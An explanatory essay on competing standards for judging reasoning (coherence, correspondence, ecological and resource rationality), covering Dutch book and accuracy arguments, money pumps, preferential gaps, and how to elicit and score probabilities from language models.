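# Ecological rationality and coherence norms as standards for judging AI reasoning

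## What are the competing standards of good reasoning?

Rationality, in psychology, economics and philosophy, is the quality of reasoning or choosing well. Researchers have never agreed on a standard for judging it in people or, more recently, in computer programs. Some check whether a person's beliefs and choices are consistent with each other. Others check whether the beliefs are true and the choices work out. A newer group asks whether the person made good use of the time and mental capacity available. These standards often give the same verdict, but when they don't, the same person can look foolish under one and sensible under another. Psychologists have argued for about fifty years over which verdict to accept.

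### Coherence and correspondence

Coherence is consistency among a reasoner's beliefs or choices under the rules of logic, probability or expected utility, whether or not the beliefs are true. (Expected utility is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.) For example, someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance must give no rain a 30% chance, and someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must prefer tea to water. We can check both requirements from the person's beliefs and preferences alone. A common argument for the standard is that an incoherent person is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together lose money whatever happens.

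Correspondence is the fit between judgments and the world. Researchers measure it by accuracy or by success at a goal, which requires observing the world as well as the judgments.

*How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) illustrates the difference between the two standards with an example. Suppose a person gives 99% to the claim that HIV does not cause AIDS and 1% to the claim that it does. These beliefs are coherent because the numbers add up to 100%, but acting on them would be disastrous. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar view and failed to start a timely treatment programme, which by one estimate led to some 330,000 deaths. Suppose another person gives 99.9% to the claim that HIV causes AIDS and 1% to the claim that it does not. Those numbers add up to 100.9%, which breaks the rules of probability, but this person's beliefs fit the evidence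 far better and would have led them to provide the drugs.

The example is a little contrived. The incoherence is tiny, and anyone could fix it by changing the 1% to 0.1% without losing accuracy. The example therefore shows that coherence is not enough for good reasoning, but not that incoherence is ever useful. Arkes and his co-authors also argue for something closer to the claim that incoherence can be useful, on the ground that useful rules of behaviour can lead to inconsistent choices, and most of the real disagreement is about this argument. A person who gave 100% to every truth and 0% to every falsehood would automatically be coherent, so accuracy and coherence diverge only when a reasoner is unsure or mistaken about something, as all real reasoners are.

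Correspondence is also complicated as a standard, because accuracy can differ from success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of credit-card fraud. If fewer than 3% of transactions are fraudulent, a program that labels every transaction legitimate will be right more than 97% of the time but detect no fraud. Whether that counts as good judgment depends on what the bank wanted the program to do.

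### How the dispute arose

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions will choose as if maximising expected utility. The philosopher Edward Stein later named the view that developed around such results the "Standard Picture". The blog series *Inquiry under bounds* describes it as the view that rationality consists only of consistency or coherence.

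Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and computer science, objected in 1955 that no living creature has the information or computing power the theory assumes. He wanted to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with something an actual organism could manage, and he called the result bounded rationality. His best-known suggestion was satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough and taking the first option that meets that standard. Simon also thought that a rational strategy had to suit the environment as well as the mind, and he later compared mind and environment to the blades of a pair of scissors.

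The psychologist Egon Brunswik had taken a different approach to the environment. He argued that people cannot perceive most things of interest directly and have to infer them from cues, some of which are much more reliable than others. Assessing a person therefore means comparing the cues they rely on with the cues that are informative in their environment, and checking how accurate their judgments are. Brunswik concluded that the situations in an experiment should be a representative sample of those the subject normally faces, a requirement that also matters for tests of AI.

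In 1967, Peterson and Beach reviewed 110 articles and found that the laws of statistics were a decent first approximation to how people draw inferences. Then, in a series of papers from the early 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people depart from those laws systematically. They traced the errors to heuristics, which are simple rules for judging or choosing that ignore part of the available information. Their research programme became known as "heuristics and biases".

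One of their problems shows how the method works. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that the witness identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue? The witness would correctly report a Blue cab in 0.15 × 0.80 = 12% of cases and mistake a Green cab for a Blue one in 0.85 × 0.20 = 17% of cases. So the probability is 12/29, or about 41%. The typical answer among several hundred people was 80%. They had used the witness's reliability and ignored the base rate, which is the share of Blue cabs in the city.

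This is a coherence test. The cab was fictional, so the experimenters compared people's answers with the answer a rule of probability gives for the numbers in the story. The decision theorist Isaac Levi replied that the story was so ambiguous that using the base rate would be the real fallacy.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, turned such objections into a rival programme in the 1990s. Much of this history comes from his own account, *The rationality wars* (2024), which he presents as a contestant's view. He argued in part that the famous errors shrink when experimenters present the problem differently. Tversky and Kahneman had described a woman, Linda, to sound like a feminist, and most people then judged "bank teller and feminist" more probable than "bank teller", which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When Klaus Fiedler asked how many of a group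 of such women would fit each description, the error rate fell from 77% to 27%. In another well-known problem, people ignored base rates when a text told them that a description had been drawn at random. When Gigerenzer's group let people draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, this neglect largely disappeared.

He also points out that the studies before 1970, which found that people reason well, mostly used real urns and balls and gave people a chance to learn, while the later, less favorable studies used short written stories. That seems a plausible explanation for much of the discrepancy, but not all of it, since 27% is still a large share of people to get the Linda problem wrong.

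The larger part of Gigerenzer's case concerned the standard itself. Ecological rationality is the view that a reasoning method is rational to the extent that it succeeds in the environment where people use it. "Environment" here means the tasks people use the method for, how often each occurs, their statistical structure, and the payoffs for success and failure. On this view, a heuristic can be badly suited to a particular environment but not irrational in itself, and a rule such as take-the-best, which uses a single good cue and ignores the rest, may be the smart choice. Gigerenzer says he needed a new term because both of his opponents had taken over Simon's term, "bounded rationality". Economists used it for optimising under constraints, and the biases researchers used it for irrationality.

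Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996, defending their norms and accusing Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism". Some philosophers have since suggested that the two camps mostly agree and differ in emphasis, with one side more pessimistic about human rationality and the other more optimistic. Gigerenzer rejects this, and he has a point, because two people can agree on every experimental result and still disagree on whether an inconsistent but successful person has made a mistake.

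Kenneth Hammond, a psychologist who had developed Brunswik's ideas, argued in 1996 that one camp had been testing coherence and the other correspondence, and that their conclusions about human competence followed largely from that choice. Research on base rates illustrates this. Dunwoody, Goodie and Mahan (2005) had people earn points by predicting which of two events would come next, using a base rate and a cue. When relying on the base rate earned 10% more points, people followed it 69% of the time; when it earned 10% fewer, they followed it 26% of the time. People are bad with base rates when judged by the cab problem, but by this test they are fairly sensitive to whether base rates are worth using. Hammond's labels fit individual tests better than whole schools, however, because researchers on biases have also done a lot of work on whether people's confidence matches their accuracy, which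 is a question of correspondence.

### Counting the cost of thinking

Neither camp had a precise account of how much thinking a reasoner ought to do. Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory some of its best-known axioms, saw the difficulty early. To comply fully with the theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that including the cost of thinking in the theory would lead to paradox, but said he couldn't demonstrate it.

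In the 1990s, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed a standard for designing programs. A program is bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run. Some program can always meet this standard, because the definition compares only programs the machine can run. Psychologists then applied the idea to people in resource-rational analysis, which judges a reasoner against the best use it could make of its limited time and computation. A quick and slightly wrong answer can pass if the benefit of more thought would not have justified the extra time and computation. The net benefit of thinking further, after accounting for the resources it uses, is called the value of computation.

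Published descriptions of resource rationality differ on whether it is a standard for judging reasoning. Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as the use of strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources, which sounds like a standard. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) call the approach a methodological device for building models of the mind and deny that they designed it as a new norm for assessing people's judgments. Still, anyone who has worked out the best a limited reasoner could do can compare actual reasoning against it, and it would be odd never to do so.

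### Scoring a probability

Calibration, one of two common measures of correspondence, is the agreement between a forecaster's stated confidence in claims and how often those claims turn out true. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give 70% confidence should turn out true. Measuring calibration requires many claims because a single claim is either true or false.

The Brier score works on any number of claims, even one. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and lower is better. In the HIV example, the coherent denier gave 0.99 to a false claim and 0.01 to a true one. Both miss by 0.99, so the score is 0.99², or about 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. The incoherent believer missed by 0.001 on the true claim and by 0.01 on the false one. The squares are 0.000001 and 0.0001,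 which average to about 0.00005. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% to everything would score 0.25, far better than the denier.

### Getting a probability out of a language model

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whether an AI system's behaviour fits the norms of rationality is entirely an empirical question, even if whether the system "reasons" at all depends partly on how the word is defined. People sometimes assume instead that a machine must be rational by definition. Testing whether behaviour fits the norms requires numbers, and how an experimenter obtains them affects the result.

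A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. They usually then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

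An experimenter can get a probability for a claim by asking the model for one, and the model writes an answer such as "80%". The experimenter can also ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probabilities of the tokens. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the experimenter usually divides the probability of "Yes" by the total of the two, which gives 0.60/0.80, or 75%.

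It isn't obvious that either the probability a model writes in its answer or the probability it assigns to tokens is its degree of belief. The written number is itself generated text, and since the software often picks tokens partly at random, it can change from one run to the next. Some apparent incoherence may be this kind of noise. Token probabilities avoid this problem, but they measure how likely a word is to come next, which depends on the phrasing of the question as well as on the facts. Some companies also don't show them to outsiders.

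A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write out its working before it answers, sometimes at length. The extra working often helps with hard problems, but it takes time and money, so an evaluator can ask the resource-rational question of whether the benefit justifies the time and money spent. The working also makes the token method less useful, because once it has reached "so the answer must be yes", the token "Yes" is nearly certain to follow, however shaky the earlier steps were. The experimenter then has to ask the model for a number, or run it many times and count how often it answers yes.

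### Why the choice of standard matters

Doing well on one standard doesn't guarantee doing well on the others. Adam and Reyna (2005) found that some of experts' judgments about sexually transmitted infections agreed closely with the facts, but they also found large errors of coherence when they compared the judgments with each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, meeting one standard may even get in the way of meeting the other.

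In a 2013 experiment, Jarvstad and colleagues found that differences in assessment largely explained why psychologists had long thought people were close to optimal when they move and perceive, but poor when they reason about probabilities. Participants pointed at targets on a touch screen, chose between gambles and did some mental arithmetic. Most of the gap disappeared when the team controlled for the differences in how earlier researchers had assessed such tasks. People did well at both pointing and choosing under the standard from the movement studies, and badly at both under the standard from the reasoning studies.

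A language model's forecasts may be more accurate than any human's even if the probabilities it gives for yes and no on the same question add up to 110%. Another model may give probabilities that add up to 100% on a subject it gets badly wrong. An evaluator who checks whether the probabilities add up and one who compares the forecasts with outcomes will rank these two models in opposite orders, without either making an error.

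## Why would rational beliefs and preferences have to be coherent?

Suppose a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.4. The two add up to 1.1, so they are incoherent, but it isn't obvious what harm this does. Philosophers and statisticians have two main arguments that she has made a mistake, one about betting and one about accuracy. Similar arguments about preferences are more controversial.

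### A bet she is sure to lose

Suppose the forecaster treats her probabilities as prices. She thinks 70 cents is fair for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 40 cents is fair for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. An opponent sells her both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so she gets $1 back and loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. If her probabilities had added up to less than 1, the opponent could have profited by buying the tickets from her instead.

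The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey mentioned the danger of a Dutch book in passing in 1926. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti later proved that stated probabilities for a finite set of events avoid a Dutch book if and only if they extend to a probability measure. That means someone could assign probabilities to all the possible outcomes, with none below 0 and all adding up to 1, that reproduce every stated number.

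*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that half of the theorem is easy to prove. If such a measure exists, every bet at the stated prices has an expected profit of zero under it, and so does any combination of those bets. That would be impossible if the combination lost money in every outcome. The harder half is proving that incoherent prices always allow a Dutch book, however many events there are and however they overlap.

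Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to measure how incoherent a set of probabilities is. Write pᵢ for the probability stated for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The opponent stakes bᵢ on event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it. The arbitrage profit is the most the opponent can guarantee:

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

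The sum is the opponent's profit in outcome j. We take the minimum because a guaranteed profit has to hold even in the opponent's worst outcome. The limit on total stakes stops the opponent from doubling the profit by doubling every bet. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly.

Against our forecaster, the opponent's best plan is to bet 0.5 against each event. If it rains, the opponent loses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on the bet against rain and wins 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on the bet against dry weather. If it stays dry, the opponent wins 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 on the first bet and loses 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 on the second. The opponent makes a profit of 0.05 either way.

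Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same answer. Here the dual is to find the coherent forecast closest to the stated one, where distance is the largest change to any single number. The closest coherent pair to 0.7 and 0.4 is 0.65 and 0.35, which changes each number by 0.05. If 0.65 and 0.35 were the true chances, each of the forecaster's prices would be wrong by 0.05 per unit staked, so an opponent with one unit to stake could expect to make at most 0.05. A guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so the opponent can't guarantee more than 0.05 either.

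The profit can be much smaller than the gap in the probabilities. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a language model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a stock's return falling in one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two combined. The separate probabilities add up to 0.7833, which leaves a gap of about 0.033. The opponent earns only about 0.011, because the stake has to be spread over three bets. The measure also depends on which questions the experimenter asks. If nobody had asked our forecaster about dry weather, her 0.7 for rain would not have revealed any incoherence.

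### Does she have to take the bets?

*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) divides such arguments into three premises. One is the Dutch book theorem, which nobody disputes. The other two must connect a person's beliefs with the bets they find acceptable and explain why being open to a sure loss is irrational.

Both steps are open to objections, many of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. The forecaster can refuse to bet, or may never meet an opponent clever enough to exploit her. She could even make a certain profit of 10 cents if someone foolishly bought both tickets from her for $1.10. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book" and points out that a simple version of the argument would support incoherence just as well as coherence. His repair is to assume that people accept favorable bets as well as fair ones. A coherent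 forecaster with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35 would then also sell both tickets for $1.10, so incoherence exposes her to a sure loss without offering any gain that coherence doesn't.

Another problem is that two bets can each be acceptable without being acceptable together. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might take either of two $2 bets but not both, because losing both would mean walking home. Defenders usually reply by measuring the bets in utility instead of money, but then they have to assume that the utilities of separate bets add up.

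Brian Hedden's objection is more awkward for our example. We normally judge whether a bet is fair by its expected value, which we calculate by assuming that the probability of losing is 1 minus the probability of winning. Our forecaster's two probabilities don't add up to 1. If she uses both of them, the 70-cent rain ticket has an expected value of 0.7 × 30 − 0.4 × 70 = −7 cents, so she turns it down. She also turns down the 40-cent ticket, at −4 cents. The most she would pay is about 63.6 cents for the rain ticket and 36.4 cents for the other, which add up to $1, so the opponent can't exploit her with these tickets. The Dutch book works only if she prices each ticket from one of her probabilities and ignores the other.

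Many philosophers therefore read the argument as showing an inconsistency, with the lost money as an illustration. Ramsey wrote that the choices of such a person "would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". The two tickets together are worth exactly $1, but the forecaster who prices them separately values them at $1.10. This seems the best version of the argument because it doesn't depend on clever opponents, though it still applies only to people whose probabilities guide their choices in the way described.

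Incoherence can be reasonable. A coherent person gives every necessary truth a probability of 100%, so someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved and gives it 90% is incoherent, though 90% may be a sensible response to what they know. To follow the rules of probability fully, a person would have to know all of logic and mathematics, and no real reasoner does.

### Accuracy without any betting

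In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument for coherence that does not rely on bets. We can illustrate it by scoring a forecaster on her total squared error, which is the Brier score before averaging.

| Probabilities for rain and no rain | Total squared error if it rains | Total squared error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 | 0.7² + 0.6² = 0.85 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.245 | 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845 |

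The coherent pair is more accurate in both cases, so the forecaster can improve her score without learning anything more about the weather. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it is better however things turn out.

The reason can be seen on a graph with the probability of rain on one axis and the probability of no rain on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every coherent pair of probabilities lies on the straight line between them. The forecaster's point lies off the line, so moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends.

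The gain is only 0.005 in each case, though, which is 2% of the error if it rains and 0.6% if it doesn't. In general, if two such numbers add up to 1 + e, the repair reduces the total squared error by e²/2, so a forecaster whose numbers add up to 1.02 would gain only 0.0002. Knowing more about the weather matters far more. If it rains, a forecaster who said 0.8 and 0.2 has an error of only 0.08, and an incoherent one who said 0.9 and 0.2 does better still, at 0.05. Dominance therefore means only that each incoherent forecast has a coherent forecast close by that is sure to beat it, not that coherent forecasters are more accurate than incoherent ones.

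The result extends well beyond squared error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a theorem for scores that are continuous and strictly proper. A score is strictly proper if people with coherent probabilities always expect to do best by keeping them. Under any such score, every incoherent forecast has a coherent forecast that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent forecast.

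The argument for coherence depends on the condition on scores. If we used the plain distance from the truth instead of its square, the original pair would have a total error of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 if it rains and 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 if it doesn't. The repaired pair would have the same errors, so the argument would fail. Plain distance isn't strictly proper, since someone who thinks rain is 70% likely would expect to do best by saying 100%. That is a good reason to avoid it when paying forecasters, but it is less clear that this makes it the wrong measure of accuracy.

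Ben Levinstein points out that how much a belief matters can depend on how things turn out. Beliefs about a particular person's well-being matter much more if you meet and fall in love with them than if you never meet. Once the weights in the score vary in this way, the score is no longer strictly proper and the dominance argument fails. The argument still seems sound for something like a weather forecast, where the weights can stay fixed. There it is harder to escape than the Dutch book argument, because the forecaster can't decline to be accurate or inaccurate.

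### Changing one's mind

Both arguments concern a person's probabilities at a single time. The standard norm for changing them is conditionalization. On learning some evidence, a person's new probability for a claim should be the old probability of the claim and the evidence together, divided by the old probability of the evidence. Bayes' rule is the formula for working this out from how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true:

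P(claim given evidence) = P(evidence given claim) × P(claim) / P(evidence)

Suppose the forecaster has changed her probability of rain to 0.65. She gives a probability of 0.5 that the barometer will fall overnight, and 0.4 that it will fall and rain will follow. If it falls, she should raise her probability of rain to 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

Coherence at each moment doesn't force her to do this. Ian Hacking pointed out in 1967 that she could jump to any other coherent pair, such as 0.1 and 0.9, without exposing herself to a Dutch book at the new prices. David Lewis answered by letting the opponent bet both before and after the evidence arrives.

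Suppose she plans to move only to 0.7 if the barometer falls. The opponent first sells her a rain ticket for 80 cents, with a full refund if the barometer doesn't fall, which is fair by her own numbers. If the barometer falls, the opponent buys the ticket back for 70 cents, which is now her fair price, so she loses 10 cents. The opponent also gets her to bet 5 cents at even odds that the barometer will fall. If it falls, she loses 10 cents on the ticket and wins 5 on the bet. If it doesn't, she gets her refund and loses the 5-cent bet. Either way, she is down 5 cents. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) works through a similar set of three wagers with a sure loss of 2 cents.

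This argument requires more assumptions than the earlier one. The opponent has to know in advance how the person will respond to the evidence, and according to a 2019 abstract by Dmitri Gallow on PhilArchive, the theorems behind such arguments require substantial assumptions about what evidence she might receive. The argument counts against planning to update in some other way. It doesn't apply to someone who has no plan and simply finds the next morning that 0.7 seems right, because the opponent can't know her response beforehand.

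### The conditions on preferences

For preferences, the consistency conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem are four axioms about lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Only people who meet all four choose as if maximising expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person likes one at least as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if they like X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, they like X at least as much as Z.
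- Independence: if they prefer X to Y, they also prefer a given chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the remaining chance leads to the same thing in both cases.
- Continuity: if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse.

Savage extended the result to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. His axioms are only about preferences, and he derived both utilities and probabilities from those preferences. If the forecaster doesn't care whether she wins a prize when it rains or wins the same prize when a red ball is drawn from an urn that is 65% red, her probability for rain is 0.65.

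The independence axiom is the one people most famously violate. Many people would choose $1 million for sure over an even chance of $3 million, but would choose a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing added to both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the sure $1 million to also prefer the two-in-three chance of $1 million. Maurice Allais used examples of this kind against the theory, and the preferences don't look obviously foolish.

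### Paying for what one already has

The usual defense of the axioms is the money pump, and the fullest treatment of it is Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). One of his examples shows how easily preferences can form a cycle. Suppose our forecaster can't taste the difference one lump of sugar makes to her coffee, and she prefers less sugar when she can't taste a difference. She therefore prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three.

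She starts with a one-lump cup. A trader offers her a three-lump cup for it, and she accepts. He then offers her a two-lump cup for the three-lump one, and she accepts. When he offers her the original cup for the two-lump one plus a cent, she pays, and ends up with the cup she started with and one cent less.

The trick works only if she doesn't look ahead. Gustafsson agrees that it isn't convincing, because someone who knows the whole sequence can reason backwards from the end. She knows she would pay for the last swap, so agreeing to the second would leave her with one lump and a cent less. She prefers the three lumps she would have after the first swap, so she refuses the second and pays nothing.

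The trader could get around this by repeating refused offers, up to a total of three offers. Reasoning backwards then leads the agent to accept every swap and pay. But this reasoning assumes she trusts herself to choose sensibly even at points she could reach only by making a mistake, and Gustafsson concedes that rationality can't require such trust.

His preferred version avoids the problem by asking for the money first. The trader will make up to three offers and will leave as soon as she accepts one. The first is to keep her one-lump cup for a cent, the second is to swap it for two lumps, and the third is to swap it for three. She would accept the third offer if she reached it, so refusing the second would leave her with three lumps. She prefers two, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first would therefore leave her with two lumps. She prefers one lump, even at the cost of a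 cent, so she pays at once for a cup she could have kept by refusing all three offers.

A similar money pump works against people who violate independence. Suppose the person in the Allais example has a two-in-three chance of reaching a coin toss for $3 million, which gives her a one-in-three chance of the money overall. The trader promises that if she reaches the toss, she can have $1 million instead. She knows she would accept, which turns her lottery into a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and she likes that less. So she pays now to have the later offer removed. Continuity is harder to defend. Someone who would refuse any risk of sudden death, however small, in exchange for a second candy bar violates it. Gustafsson can show only that such people will pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in probability, which he calls almost a money pump.

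This argument relies on the principle that a choice should depend only on the options still available. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects that a person with a memory could consider the whole sequence of offers, plan to refuse them all, and stick to the plan. Gustafsson replies that sticking to it would mean refusing three lumps at the last offer while preferring them, which is irrational if her preferences already include everything she cares about. If making the plan changes her preferences, she avoids the pump because they are no longer cyclic. The reply is reasonable as an account of what preference means. It is less persuasive to someone who judges people by how they fare, since the coffee drinker who sticks to her plan keeps her cup without losing any money.

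Gustafsson assumes that if someone's preferences would force them into an irrational choice in even one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, however unlikely the person is to meet a trader who would exploit them. He isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences harm people. Whether real people lose money this way is an empirical question, and his argument would hold even if none of them did.

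### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is a stronger requirement than it looks, because a person who has to choose between two options may still be unable to rank them. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that there are two ways to lack a preference, indifference and a preferential gap. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. If you have a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may still leave you without a preference. A person with a preferential gap isn't maximising expected utility.

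Thornley criticises an argument used in AI safety. Some researchers have argued that an agent will lose things it values unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Sufficiently advanced AI systems, they say, will avoid such losses and will therefore be expected-utility maximisers. They often cite "coherence theorems" for the first claim, but Thornley examined the theorems and found that none establishes it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage contain nothing about losses. Dutch book theorems are about losses but constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

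The remaining argument for completeness is the money pump. Suppose an agent with the gap holds the egg and a dollar. It might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar poorer. But its preferences don't force it to make either swap. Thornley suggests that it could follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, it would refuse the egg alone. If the agent knows what offers are coming, reasons backwards and has transitive strict preferences, this policy protects it from every money pump for completeness without ever requiring it to act against a preference.

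Gustafsson gives a longer money pump in which an agent with gaps pays at the first step, as a precaution against what it might choose later. But this pump again relies on the principle that past options don't matter, which Thornley's policy breaks. Gustafsson answers that an agent with no preference between the album and the egg alone can rationally drop the policy when the time comes. Even if that is true, it doesn't support the AI safety claim, which is a prediction about what advanced systems will do. A system can follow a policy reliably even if rationality would allow it to stop.

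One critic of Thornley's essay replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a definite price for switching between any two states of the world, and nobody can profit by trading it through a series of states back to where it started. Then the agent can't pay to go from a first state to a second, pay again to go from the second to a third, and be willing to return to the first for free. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. The critic granted that the proof assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of states. They agreed on nearly all the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made an error or had just left an assumption unstated. The critic thought the real gap in the case for AI risk was whether AI systems would have goals at all.

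Thornley seems right that the title phrase is misleading, but his critique doesn't apply to all of Gustafsson's arguments. Gustafsson assumes completeness when he argues for full transitivity and full independence, but not when he argues against cycles or for a weaker form of independence, which forbids preferring X to Y while preferring a chance of Y to the same chance of X. An agent with incomplete preferences still has reason to avoid these more blatant inconsistencies.

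### What coherence leaves open

Representation theorems, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, show that a person's choices meet certain axioms if and only if the choices fit some objective. They don't show that the person has that objective in mind or calculates anything, or that breaking an axiom will leave them worse off. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, considers the "if and only if" form useful for testing AI systems, because a system that passes a complete test of its choices needs no further test of its consistency on those data.

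It still matters which axioms the tester picks. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. Savage's axioms rule out this pair of preferences, and Gustafsson gives a money-pump argument against it. Andrews notes that some would want an AI system to be wary of unknown odds, and that weaker sets of axioms allow this wariness.

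Whichever set of axioms the tester picks, very different beliefs and preferences can satisfy it. Our forecaster can become coherent by moving to 0.65 and 0.35, but she could equally move to 0.05 and 0.95, or declare rain impossible. Bayes' rule won't necessarily correct her afterwards. It multiplies the starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so if she starts at zero, she stays at zero however far the barometer falls. The axioms constrain her utilities just as little. She could value getting soaked above everything else, leave her umbrella at home whenever she expected rain, and still satisfy every axiom.

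## Does incoherence cost people anything?

Money-pump arguments don't show whether inconsistent people lose out in practice, but many psychologists and economists have assumed that they do. Arkes and colleagues searched a database of academic publications for studies in which people broke a rule of coherence and were worse off for it in some way, and found very few. They also argued that breaking the rules can be sensible and that nobody could follow all of them.

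### The search for victims

They searched for articles on money pumps or Dutch books that also dealt with transitivity and found 107. None described a real person who had been repeatedly exploited through cyclic preferences.

In experiments on preference reversals, people choose between two gambles and also put a price on each. In one well-known pair, from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), the safer gamble offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The riskier one offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. On average they are worth almost the same, about $3.86 and $3.85. Many people would rather play the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

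A trader could exploit someone whose choices and prices conflict. Suppose a woman would rather play the safer of two gambles but prices it at $3 and the riskier one at $5. The trader sells her the riskier gamble for $5, lets her swap it for the safer one, and buys that back for $3. She now has no gamble and is $2 poorer.

Arkes and colleagues found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related effects, but only four tested whether people lost anything as a result. In *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2003), the reversal rate started at 33%, halved after three rounds of arbitrage, and was below 5% after nine. People stopped reversing their preferences by lowering the values they stated, and the improvement carried over to hypothetical choices outside the market.

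Two of the other experiments had similar results. Chu and Chu (1990) counted 39 reversals before arbitrage and 5 after at most two trades. In a group with no limit on trades, the count fell from 55 to 1 after three trades. Cherry and Shogren (2007) found that reversals disappeared in all but 2 of 54 participants after three rounds. The result was weaker in Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), where reversals were already rare and did not become rarer, but the average loss on each one fell by 39%.

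Arkes and colleagues found even less evidence of harm for other rules. Hundreds of studies show framing effects, in which people choose differently when an experimenter describes the same options in another way. Only one group of these studies came close to measuring whether this harmed anyone. In them, people negotiated deals described as gains or as losses, and in some business school classes the number of successful deals could affect their grade. The gain descriptions usually led to more settlements, but the loss descriptions could lead to higher combined profits, so it isn't clear which description left people worse off.

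They also looked through 200 publications on whether adding a third option changes people's choice between the first two, and again found none that demonstrated harm. Finally, they asked roughly 1,000 researchers on a professional mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents named ten studies, and only one seemed worth a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that broke the rule behind the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman had found something similar in 1983 with real payoffs.

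### What the missing evidence means

Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for costs does not show that there are none. Researchers may have thought the costs too obvious to need testing, or they may have looked, found nothing and had trouble publishing. The first explanation probably matters more for preference reversals, since so few of the articles tested for a cost at all.

The four arbitrage experiments are also better evidence of a cost than they first appear. People could lose money on their reversals, and they reduced their losses after the experimenters exploited those reversals. This shows that people correct themselves when a loss is quick, visible and repeated. Many important choices aren't like that. Someone might choose a pension or a cancer treatment only once, and may never find out if the wording of the options swayed the decision.

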